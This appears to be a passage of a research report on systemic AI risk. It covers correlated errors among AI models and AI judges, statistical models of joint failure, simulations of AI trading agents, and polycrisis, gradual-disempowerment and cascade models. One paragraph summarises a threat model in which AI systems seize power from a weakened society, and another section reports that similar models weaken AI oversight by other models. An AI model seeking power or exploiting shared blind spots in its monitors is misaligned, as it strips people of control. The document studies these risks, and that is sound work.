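*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) roughly estimates β from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families together gave about as much information as two independent judges. By the effective-number formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, β is about 0.46. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, the expected β for control electronics of deliberately different designs is 0.005 to 0.05. The estimate of 0.46 is far higher, but it is the highest value consistent with the data, and it holds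 only if a shared fault is certain to defeat every judge.

That all-or-nothing assumption is the model's main weakness when applied to AI harms. A flood disables every pump in the room, but a new attack tool only makes a breach at each company more likely.

### The Gaussian copula and the credit crisis

Before 2008, banks and rating agencies had to estimate how often many borrowers would default together. They knew roughly how often one borrower defaults. To get from there to the whole pool, many used the *Gaussian copula*, which David Li had proposed for credit risk in 2000. In its simplest form it works like this:

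1. Give each borrower a hidden score, √r × M + √(1 − r) × Z. M is a random number from a bell curve that is the same for all borrowers and represents the state of the economy. Z is a separate random number for each borrower.
2. Count a borrower as defaulting if the score falls below a cutoff. For a default rate of 1%, the cutoff is −2.33.
3. Choose r, the correlation between the hidden scores, to match data on how borrowers' fortunes move together.

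Extreme events are nearly independent in a bell-curve model. When one borrower's score is extreme, the chance that a second borrower's is too shrinks towards zero as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter, unless r is exactly 1. The model therefore gives a low probability to a disaster that hits almost everyone. When house prices fell across the United States, mortgages in different regions defaulted together far more often than banks' models had implied. The curve's shape explains only part of this error. Analysts had also relied on default data from years of rising prices, like the assessor whose ten years of records contain no bad year.

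The hundred stressors show how much the shape matters. The last three rows below all have the same average, one episode a year, and the same correlation between any two stressors, 0.104.

| Link between the stressors | Ten or more episodes in a year | Fifty or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000076% | Practically 0 |
| Beta-factor model (β about 10%) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian copula (r about 0.47) | 2.4% | 0.04% |
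| One bad year in 20 | 4.7% | Practically 0 |

Someone who had measured only the average and the correlation couldn't tell which of these three rows was right. Which link is most dangerous also depends on how many episodes institutions can handle at once. The occasional bad year is the biggest threat if they can handle nine, but the rare event that sets off everything is worse if they can handle 49. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a similar example for a large panel of AI agents that decides by majority vote. With a failure rate of 5.5% per agent and a correlation of 0.12, the panel fails 0.7% of the time under an all-or-nothing model, but its failure rate could be as high as 3.1% under other models with the same per-agent rate and correlation.

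AI systems appear to have the same problem as the mortgages. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. A Gaussian copula that Chen fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and an alternative that allows for more joint extremes predicted 2.6%. Chen attributes the gap to problems that make every model fail at once, an effect that no statistic about pairs can capture.

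The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would inflate it. Its statistical margin runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Chen also warns that the prediction falls to 0.16% if an analyst enters the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results as r, instead of the higher correlation between hidden scores. The 5.2% then looks about 30 times the prediction instead of roughly twice.

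### How alike AI systems are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

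*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models after correcting for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead coincide on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, those from different developers were more similar the more capable they were.

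Later studies mostly agree:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models that judge other models' answers were more accurate than open-weight judges, but their remaining errors overlapped more. The average correlation between judges from different providers was 0.42.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%.
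- *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reported error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models that settled bets on real events.

There are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 within one group of models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. On the forecasting questions described below, older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Overlap therefore depends on the task as well as the models, so an assessor can't apply a figure from one field to another.

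Buying from a different company may help less than it seems. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared error among 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true, using signals from inside the models. With one method of reading those signals, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a second method it was slightly higher. Individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than one that differs more from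 the model it checks.

The most serious challenge to all these measurements concerns the comparison with chance. Two unrelated students will fail the same exam questions if some questions are much harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. (Garg worked on both studies.)

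Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. The only evidence that a question is hard is that many models fail it, so the method will count a blind spot shared by all the models as difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished, but it returned as they added other companies' models. In the larger collection, they also found that models clustered by developer, which difficulty doesn't explain.

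This dispute matters less for adding up risks than for choosing remedies. If a question is too hard for every medical chatbot, patients get bad advice from all of them. Difficulty is then a common cause, and the assessor should leave it in the correlation. As a remedy, using a wider range of models could fix a shared blind spot but wouldn't help with questions that are too hard for all of them.

### From shared errors to simultaneous harm

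Benchmarks measure whether models fail on the same questions, but not whether harms happen at the same time, which is when institutions come under strain.

Suppose that five chatbots have equal numbers of users and each gives a wrong answer to one medical question in 1,000. On an ordinary day, a million people ask about a million different things, and about 1,000 get a wrong answer. It makes almost no difference to that total whether the five chatbots are wrong about the same things. Then a new disease breaks out, and 200,000 people ask the same question in one evening. The expected number of wrong answers is 200 in either case, but the tails differ:

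- If the chatbots' errors are unrelated, there is a 0.5% chance that at least one chatbot misleads its 40,000 users, and a one-in-100,000 chance that two or more do.
- If the errors are identical, there is a 0.1% chance that all 200,000 people get the wrong answer.

A shared error produces a cluster of harm only when the same event triggers it in many cases. This happens constantly in markets, because everyone sees the same prices and news, but it rarely happens with relationship advice.

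People also have to act on what the models tell them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events. The errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. Part of that correlation is automatic, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who picked unrelated numbers between 40% and 60% would have almost perfectly correlated errors if half the events happened.

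Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After adjusting for movement towards the truth, Spiro found that the human forecasts had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers, which is not distinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and Metaculus users forecast much better than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The result is reassuring about expert forecasters but provides little evidence about people who rely on a chatbot because its answers are better informed than their own.

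Even when institutions act on correlated outputs, the harm depends on what happens next. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who ranked real résumés with language models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used various language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may not have suited any of the jobs.

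In a second simulation, each employer had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. When all employers used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, because the candidates it favoured had more offers to choose from. Employers did best with the latest models, which were more correlated but also more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that a shared system can be at least as accurate as a diverse set of systems.

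Greater accuracy can lower the average number of episodes while leaving a serious risk of many in the same year. If a shared model halved every probability in the example of the hundred stressors, the average would fall to half an episode a year. The chance of ten or more would still be about 1%, more than 100,000 times the chance with independent stressors at the original rate.

Some common causes don't involve errors. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that converge on the same behaviour from critical services that depend on the same few cloud and model providers. An outage at one provider can stop thousands of accurate systems at once. The autumn's cyberattacks didn't require shared model errors either. The victims shared familiar weaknesses, attackers with similar tools and, in the KARTE case, a supplier. For cyber risk, a list of shared software would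 be more useful than a table of benchmark correlations.

### A model of AI wealth agents

The most detailed attempt to trace shared AI behaviour through to a loss comes from finance. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage money for many clients, using 20 large American companies and share-price data from 1990 to 2022. In the baseline, agents controlled 5% of the market.

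Each agent's opinion about the stocks has three parts. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation is personal to the client and 60% comes from the AI model. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers, a figure from Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, and the rest is specific to one provider. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, so two random clients have the same provider about 66% of the time. The correlation between their agents' opinions is therefore

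0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

By the effective-number formula, millions of such agents are equivalent to 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors. Kohli calls this limit the *monoculture floor*. Even with an enormous number of equally popular providers, the effective number of investors would rise only to about 3.5, because of the part that all models have in common.

The agents also follow automatic rules, which turned out to matter more. Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when the market becomes volatile, and three in ten halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. All of them trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large price moves.

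Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall was at least 0.62% when agents controlled 1% of the market, 1.41% when they controlled 5%, and 2.16% when they controlled 15%. Concentration among providers did not increase the fall, since replacing today's mix of providers with ten equal ones changed it by about 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Varying the agents' rules, spreading trades over five days and capping sales under stress together reduced the fall by 63%.

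The agents' opinions mostly lead them to move money from one stock to another. If every agent prefers the same carmaker, its share price rises and another company's falls, but the market as a whole hardly moves. By contrast, a shared rule for cutting holdings makes the agents sell everything at once, so even two agents with opposite opinions will sell on the same day.

When one provider went wrong, the damage depended heavily on how many agents it served. Kohli made one provider's agents falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false signal reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of how agents were divided among providers.

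Kohli also concludes, on weaker evidence, that concentration makes clients crowd into the same stocks. Switching to ten equal providers changed the measures of crowding by between +1% and −5%, which is about the size of the margins of error. The effect was probably small because the opinions common to all models remained. Making the advice more personal reduced one of the measures by 10% to 15%.

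These results come from a simulation of agents that follow fixed rules, not from language models trading real money. The simulation also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell. Its negative finding about provider concentration is still useful because it shows that highly correlated opinions don't have to produce a market-wide fall.

Experiments with learning systems and language models also suggest that a system's setting matters as much as its supplier. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents produced bank runs and similar failures whichever model family they were built on. A study for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, compared two kinds of AI investor deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Programs that learned by trial and error all rushed to withdraw, which left them worse off. Language models made different predictions about what the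 others would do, so their behaviour was less uniform but harder to anticipate.

Checking each agent separately would not reveal these problems. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) proves that trading programs can each pass an audit and still be fragile as a group if they respond to the same market factors. A supervisor worried about a sudden sell-off would learn more from counting the accounts that follow the same rule for cutting losses than from counting those that use the same chatbot.

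## Harms that weaken society's ability to cope

Harms can make one another worse even when they have no common cause. If a wave of fraud keeps a bank's investigators busy, a data theft in the same week takes longer to find. The fraud takes up some of the bank's coping capacity until the wave passes. If half the investigators then resign from exhaustion, the fraud has also damaged that capacity, and investigations stay slow until the bank has trained replacements. Both cases involve an *interaction*, in which one stressor changes the probability of another or the damage it does.

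The strength of the interaction depends on how much spare capacity there is. Suppose an incident team can resolve an average of ten cases a week, and that cases arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest standard queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its resolution is 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks, with both rates measured in cases per week.

| | Quiet team (2 cases a week) | Busy team (8 cases a week) |
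|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 hours | 3.5 days |
| One more case a week | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Capacity falls from 10 to 9 | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Both | 28 hours | Grows without limit |

For the quiet team, the two changes barely interact. Each adds about three hours, and together they add seven. For the busy team, each change alone doubles the time, but with both, nine cases arrive each week and the team can resolve only nine, so the backlog keeps growing. An assessor who had watched only quiet teams would conclude that the harms are additive.

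### Adding and multiplying

Nobody has a formula like this for a whole society, so an analyst has to choose a simpler rule. Suppose each stressor raises a baseline yearly chance of collapse by 10%. Adding the increases means each stressor adds 10% of the baseline, so n stressors raise the risk to 1 + 0.1n times the baseline. Multiplying them means each stressor adds 10% of the risk so far, so n stressors raise it to 1.1ⁿ times the baseline.

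| Number of stressors | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times the baseline | 1.21 times |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| 40 | 5 times | 45 times |

With a baseline of 0.1% a year, twenty stressors give an annual risk of collapse of 0.3% under addition and 0.67% under multiplication. Over 50 years, the chance of collapse is 14% under addition and 29% under multiplication. Multiplication also magnifies errors in the estimated effect of each stressor. If the true effect of each is between 7% and 13%, the annual risk is 2.4 to 3.6 times the baseline under addition, and 3.9 to 11.5 times under multiplication.

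Whether to add or multiply the increases in risk depends on what the stressors do. Addition suits stressors that create separate routes to collapse, such as a new kind of weapon and a new way to start a bank run. If stressors weaken separate defences, and a shock has to get past all of them to cause a collapse, the increases should be multiplied. For example, if detection, emergency response and repair each become 10% more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail rises by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33. A realistic inventory contains both kinds of stressor. If ten of the twenty stressors add new shocks and ten weaken defences, the risk is 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 times the baseline.

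To learn from data whether the effects of two stresses add or multiply, researchers would need to compare places under neither stress, each one alone, and both. Suppose that in a given year, 2% of hospitals with neither problem have to turn away emergency patients, compared with 4% of those that suffered only a cyberattack and 6% of those with only a severe staff shortage. For hospitals with both problems, addition predicts 2 + 2 + 4 = 8%, and multiplication predicts 2 × 2 × 3 = 12%. With 100 such hospitals, it would be hard to distinguish 8 failures from 12, because chance alone typically moves the count by about three. With 1,000 hospitals, the difference between 80 and 120 would be clear. Researchers would also have to rule out a third factor such as poor funding, which may leave a hospital with too few nurses, old computers and few reserves.

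Too few societies have collapsed for such a comparison to be possible. The evidence has to come from parts of society, such as hospitals, banks and city governments, and even there an assessor needs data from periods of severe strain.

### The accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies the idea of weakened resilience to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. In the best-known example, a superintelligent machine takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over time, until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

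Kasirzadeh describes four stages:

1. *Perturbation.* Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. *Propagation.* The effects reach other systems that depend on it.
3. *Compounding.* Disruptions from different sources amplify one another, and society becomes less able to correct them.
4. *Transition.* Beyond a critical threshold, a small further disturbance produces an abrupt change, as when a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

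A thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER" illustrates the process. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, by 2040 fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. Attackers then use AI to strike power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause economic crashes and riots. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

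The scenario is a weak test of the hypothesis because its trigger is so large. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would devastate a healthy society too. To isolate the effect of the earlier harms, an analyst would have to compare the outcome with that of the same attack on a society that had not suffered them. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the thresholds and building dynamic models to later work, so the hypothesis doesn't yet give a probability.

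Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that trouble can spread fast, but most of the disrupted systems recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that recovery would be impossible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect about a tenth of the world's people or more but allow eventual recovery. Their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. They note an earlier argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

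Someone estimating systemic risk can accept that argument and still need to account for how small harms accumulate. A payments network that stops working for a month has failed, even if it recovers fully. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading in which small harms accumulate into a catastrophe that is not existential.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact, so that together they are worse than the sum of their separate effects. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument that AI could cause one into three claims:

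- *Harms.* AI will cause several kinds of harm that are worth considering separately, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth.
- *Interaction.* Together, these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- *Catastrophe.* The combined damage will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or will amount to one.

To support the second claim, Bales describes four ways in which AI harms could erode society's capacity to respond to almost any problem:

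- *The social contract weakens.* Unemployment and inequality alienate people, and those who can't get into the elite try to overthrow it. The resulting conflict makes the state less effective.
- *Capacity runs out.* Governments, companies and charities spend their staff and money on some harms and have less for others. Repeated disasters also wear people out.
- *Elites fail to act.* Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix a problem may notice it least.
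- *Shared knowledge degrades.* Disinformation and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it.

Each of these harms weakens a defence that society uses against many different harms, so if Bales is right, multiplying the effects of harms gives a more accurate estimate of systemic risk than adding them.

The third claim is more speculative, as Bales acknowledges, and could come true in three ways. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control. Institutions could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow or easily measured goals. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. The first possibility seems to conflict with the second claim, since a dictatorship that controls everything needs a strong state. Bales answers that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until a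 coup succeeds and then help the new rulers build a stronger one.

The two models rest on different kinds of support at each step:

| Step | Kasirzadeh | Bales |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many separate harms | Cites earlier research | Argues briefly for each harm |
| The harms weaken coping capacity | Illustrates with the 2040 scenario | Argues, using evidence from other fields |
| The damage outpaces repair | Assumes | Assumes, by setting helpful effects aside |
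| The result is an existential catastrophe | Illustrates, and answers one objection | Argues for three speculative routes |

Bales acknowledges that the model leaves out AI's benefits, as well as the possibility that early accidents will lead to careful regulation or that AI will make governments more capable. The model also assumes, without argument, that no single actor will come to dominate the world in the coming decades and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow. These choices suit the model's purpose, which is to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, but an estimate of its probability would have to include the helpful effects.

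### Evidence from past crises

Bales's best evidence that capacity can run out comes from COVID-19 in the UK. The pandemic took up a great deal of time for government, doctors and scientists. At its peaks the health system had little spare capacity, so patients with unrelated illnesses had to compete with COVID patients for beds and staff. This is good evidence that a large shock can make other harms worse, but weaker evidence that small harms can, since they may never bring hospitals near their limits.

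Australian research on "disaster fatigue", which Bales also cites, is closer to repeated harms. It includes a study of communities in the Blue Mountains of New South Wales and suggests that a series of disasters can undermine resilience. But floods and bushfires destroy homes, so the finding may not apply to people who receive repeated notices of data leaks.

Attempts to cope with a harm can cause further damage. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own consumers, which usually pushes prices up further, according to *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, a peer-reviewed paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues. Each government's policy makes sense for its own country but reduces the supply available to others. Similarly, a bank that responds to AI-assisted fraud by freezing every suspicious payment could protect its own balance sheet but leave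 its customers' suppliers unpaid.

Arnscheidt and colleagues separate a *hazard*, the event or process that could cause harm, from *vulnerability*, the features of a system that determine how bad the result will be. They see three sources of growing vulnerability: tighter global connections, less diversity in how people can respond to disruption, and dependence on advanced technology. Connections let one region make up for another's small shortage, but they also let large failures spread.

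Their framework also includes *latent risk*, which people create now but which becomes active only under particular conditions. Suppose a hospital stops training its staff to work with paper records because its AI system is reliable. The number of incidents doesn't rise, and may fall. The lost skills matter only if the system goes down for a week, perhaps during an emergency that has already filled the wards. An inventory of past harms won't include this kind of weakness, so an assessor has to look for lost backups and skills directly.

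### Repairs that shift the burden

Even without a crisis, society can also lose its ability to correct problems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without them. People have explicit control through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because institutions depend on their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers who can also afford to buy things. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

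*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path of this kind, in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. It proposes dealing with much of the risk downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economic damage but weakens citizens' political leverage. Citizens then depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes, so they have less power to respond if the government starts to ignore them. Regulating AI-generated culture has a similar drawback, because it gives the state more power over what people read and hear.

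An assessor can't always count a safeguard as a pure reduction in risk. If the remedies for two separate stressors both depend on the same government working well, the risks now share a common cause, and a failure of that government would bring both harms back at the same time.

Kulveit and colleagues reason mostly from incentives and historical comparisons, and they don't estimate how fast the process would go. They have firmer evidence on the starting point, since labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. The size of that share shows how much influence people could lose, but its stability is a reason to doubt that they will. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks while people moved into more complex ones, which AI may also be able to do.

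### Whether societies adapt

The most serious objection to all these models is that people notice problems and act on them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes risks grow but omit feedback that would limit them, so the societies they model move towards disaster with little opposition. In reality, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 over AI, among other things. The EU's labour protections and social security may also help it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

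The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and the text mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though their resistance only leads to more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, and that a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. A government with AI-powered surveillance might also stop protests before they have any effect. But Jedlička is right that neither paper works out what happens when opposition succeeds.

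Adaptation may not be peaceful. Jedlička predicts that disputes over AI could produce serious conflict between groups that depend on the technology and groups that lose from it. The paper calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity", which could happen merely because people expect very powerful AI to arrive. Resistance could therefore make a smooth decline less likely while creating a risk of violence. A good outcome also remains possible.

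Early harms are most likely to prompt regulation when they are visible and have an obvious cause. Japan's IPA strengthened its help desk within weeks of October's surge in breach reports. A slow loss of trust or skills gives people no comparable signal. Vredenburgh made the same point about banks before 2008.

AI can also increase society's ability to cope, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do or by taking routine work off a help desk. The multiplicative model can include such improvements. If twenty stressors each raise the risk by 10% and twenty improvements each cut it by 10%, the result is (1.1 × 0.9)²⁰, or about 0.82 times the baseline. Multiplication is therefore not inherently pessimistic, but it produces frightening totals when an analyst includes the harms and leaves out the improvements.

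The main question is whether capacity erodes faster than people rebuild it. Suppose a country's emergency services start with 100 units of capacity and lose eight a year to staff exhaustion and rising demand. If reforms and better tools restore five units a year, 70 are left after a decade, which fits the accumulative story. If they restore ten, capacity grows to 120, which fits the adaptation objection. A modest error in estimating either rate is enough to mistake one case for the other.

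### Measuring capacity

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure a country's resilience to AI risks. They sort indicators into three groups, shown here with their examples for cyberattacks:

| Group | Meaning | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks |
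| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering right after a shock | Incident response; number of security professionals; speed of software patching |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the medium to long term | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure |

They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological risks. The exercise revealed some practical weaknesses, including gaps in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity. They didn't try to calculate an overall score, and they had trouble judging whether Australia's results were good enough because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no comparable assessment of other countries. Up-to-date data were also often hard to find.

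The Global Health Security Index ranks countries by their preparedness for outbreaks. Its first edition, in 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19. An index can accurately record a country's laboratories and written plans but still fail to predict how its government will use them.

Gandhi and colleagues recognise that it is hard to weight the indicators or work out how they affect one another. An assessor who wants to model interaction has a further problem, because most of the indicators measure total resources. The busy and quiet teams in the queue example have the same capacity, so a count of staff would give them the same score. Waiting times, unresolved cases and resignations would show the difference, especially if an agency recorded them weekly during a surge.

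In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators. The vulnerability indicators include how widely a company deploys its agents and how much the agents may do without approval. The coping capacity indicators include the ability to halt an agent and repair the harm it causes. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

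Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience also helps to sell products, as with security tools and identity controls for agents. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as fixed limits on what agents may do, duties to shut them down in an emergency, and remedies for people they harm. Yet "risk thresholds" and "error remediation" were among the four indicators with the most matching passages, with 25 and 15 respectively. A score based on passage counts would therefore be misleading, because a company can write at length about a safeguard without promising to provide it.

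Simons and colleagues note that they measured Microsoft's disclosures and couldn't check its actual practices. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. The researchers suggest testing this with incident databases, but companies that disclose more may also have more of their failures recorded, which would make good disclosure seem to lead to more incidents.

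## Failures that spread from one system to another

A society with plenty of coping capacity can still suffer a large loss if each failure triggers others. The simplest way to estimate how far such a cascade will go is a *branching model*, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Its main input is R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure triggers R others on average, those trigger R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average size of a cascade, including the initial failure, is

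1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until no systems are left that can fail.

Suppose twenty new uses of AI each make a country's computer systems slightly more dependent on one another, for example by replacing a manual backup with an AI agent that needs an outside supplier. Each adds 0.02 to R, and together they raise it from 0.50 to 0.90. The last column is calculated assuming that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution.

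| Changes so far | R | Average size of a cascade | Chance of 50 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.00007% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.12% |
| 19 | 0.88 | 8.3 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 10 | 4.3% |

The first of the twenty changes adds 0.08 to the average cascade size, and the last adds 1.7. An assessor who measured the first change and multiplied its effect by twenty would predict an average of 3.7, but the true average is 10. The error would be much worse for large cascades, because the twenty changes together make a cascade of 50 or more failures about 60,000 times as likely.

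The twentieth change is no more dangerous in itself than the first. Any of the twenty would have had the largest effect if it had come last, so assessing one change requires knowing how many others are already in place.

### Why most shocks die out

A branching model uses the same R for every failure. In reality, a company with ten suppliers may easily survive the loss of one, while a company with two may not. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, included this difference. The model consists of members, such as people, firms or machines, with random connections between them. Each member has a threshold, which is the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. A simulation works like this:

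1. One randomly chosen member fails.
2. Any member whose share of failed neighbours has reached its threshold also fails.
3. Failed members never recover, and the second step repeats until nothing more fails.

If every threshold is 0.18, one failed neighbour makes a member with five neighbours fail (1/5 = 0.20) but not a member with six (1/6 = 0.17). Watts calls members of the first kind vulnerable. A single failure can spread through the whole network only if connected vulnerable members form a cluster that reaches across it and the failure starts in or next to that cluster. Once the cluster has failed, members that could have survived the loss of one neighbour have lost several, so they fail too. The vulnerable cluster therefore determines how often large cascades happen, but their size depends on the whole connected network.

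Extra connections give failures more routes to spread, but they also make each member less dependent on any one neighbour. In a densely connected network, almost every shock dies out immediately, but the rare one that spreads brings down nearly everything. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 members with an average of 6.14 neighbours each, and only one shock spread across the network. Nothing about that shock would have distinguished it from the others in advance. At that rate, an assessor who watched 500 shocks would have a 61% chance of seeing no large cascade.

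Diseases behave differently, because each contact with an infected person is a separate chance of infection. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of work on spreading, notes that more neighbours make an epidemic easier to start. In a simple version of Watts's model, more neighbours eventually make large cascades impossible, because these need a threshold below one divided by the average number of neighbours. An assessor therefore has to know which kind of spreading is involved. A stolen password that opens the next company's systems works more like an infection, while a hospital that can cope with losing one supplier but not three works more like Watts's model.

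Watts found that a network is more fragile when its members' thresholds vary more. When the number of connections per member varies more, the network is usually less fragile to random shocks, but a shock to one of the best-connected members is then much more dangerous than a shock to an average member.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications to control them, and communications need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2010, modelled two networks of this kind. Each member of network A depends on one member of network B, and the reverse. The cascade begins when a random share of A fails:

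1. The partners of the failed members in B fail too.
2. Some surviving members of A have now lost their connection to the largest remaining group in A. The model counts them as failed, and their partners in B fail.
3. These losses cut other members of B off from the largest group in B, so they and their partners in A fail.
4. The process continues back and forth until neither network loses any more members.

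For random networks in which each member has an average of four connections, the equations give the following results.

| Initial failures | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
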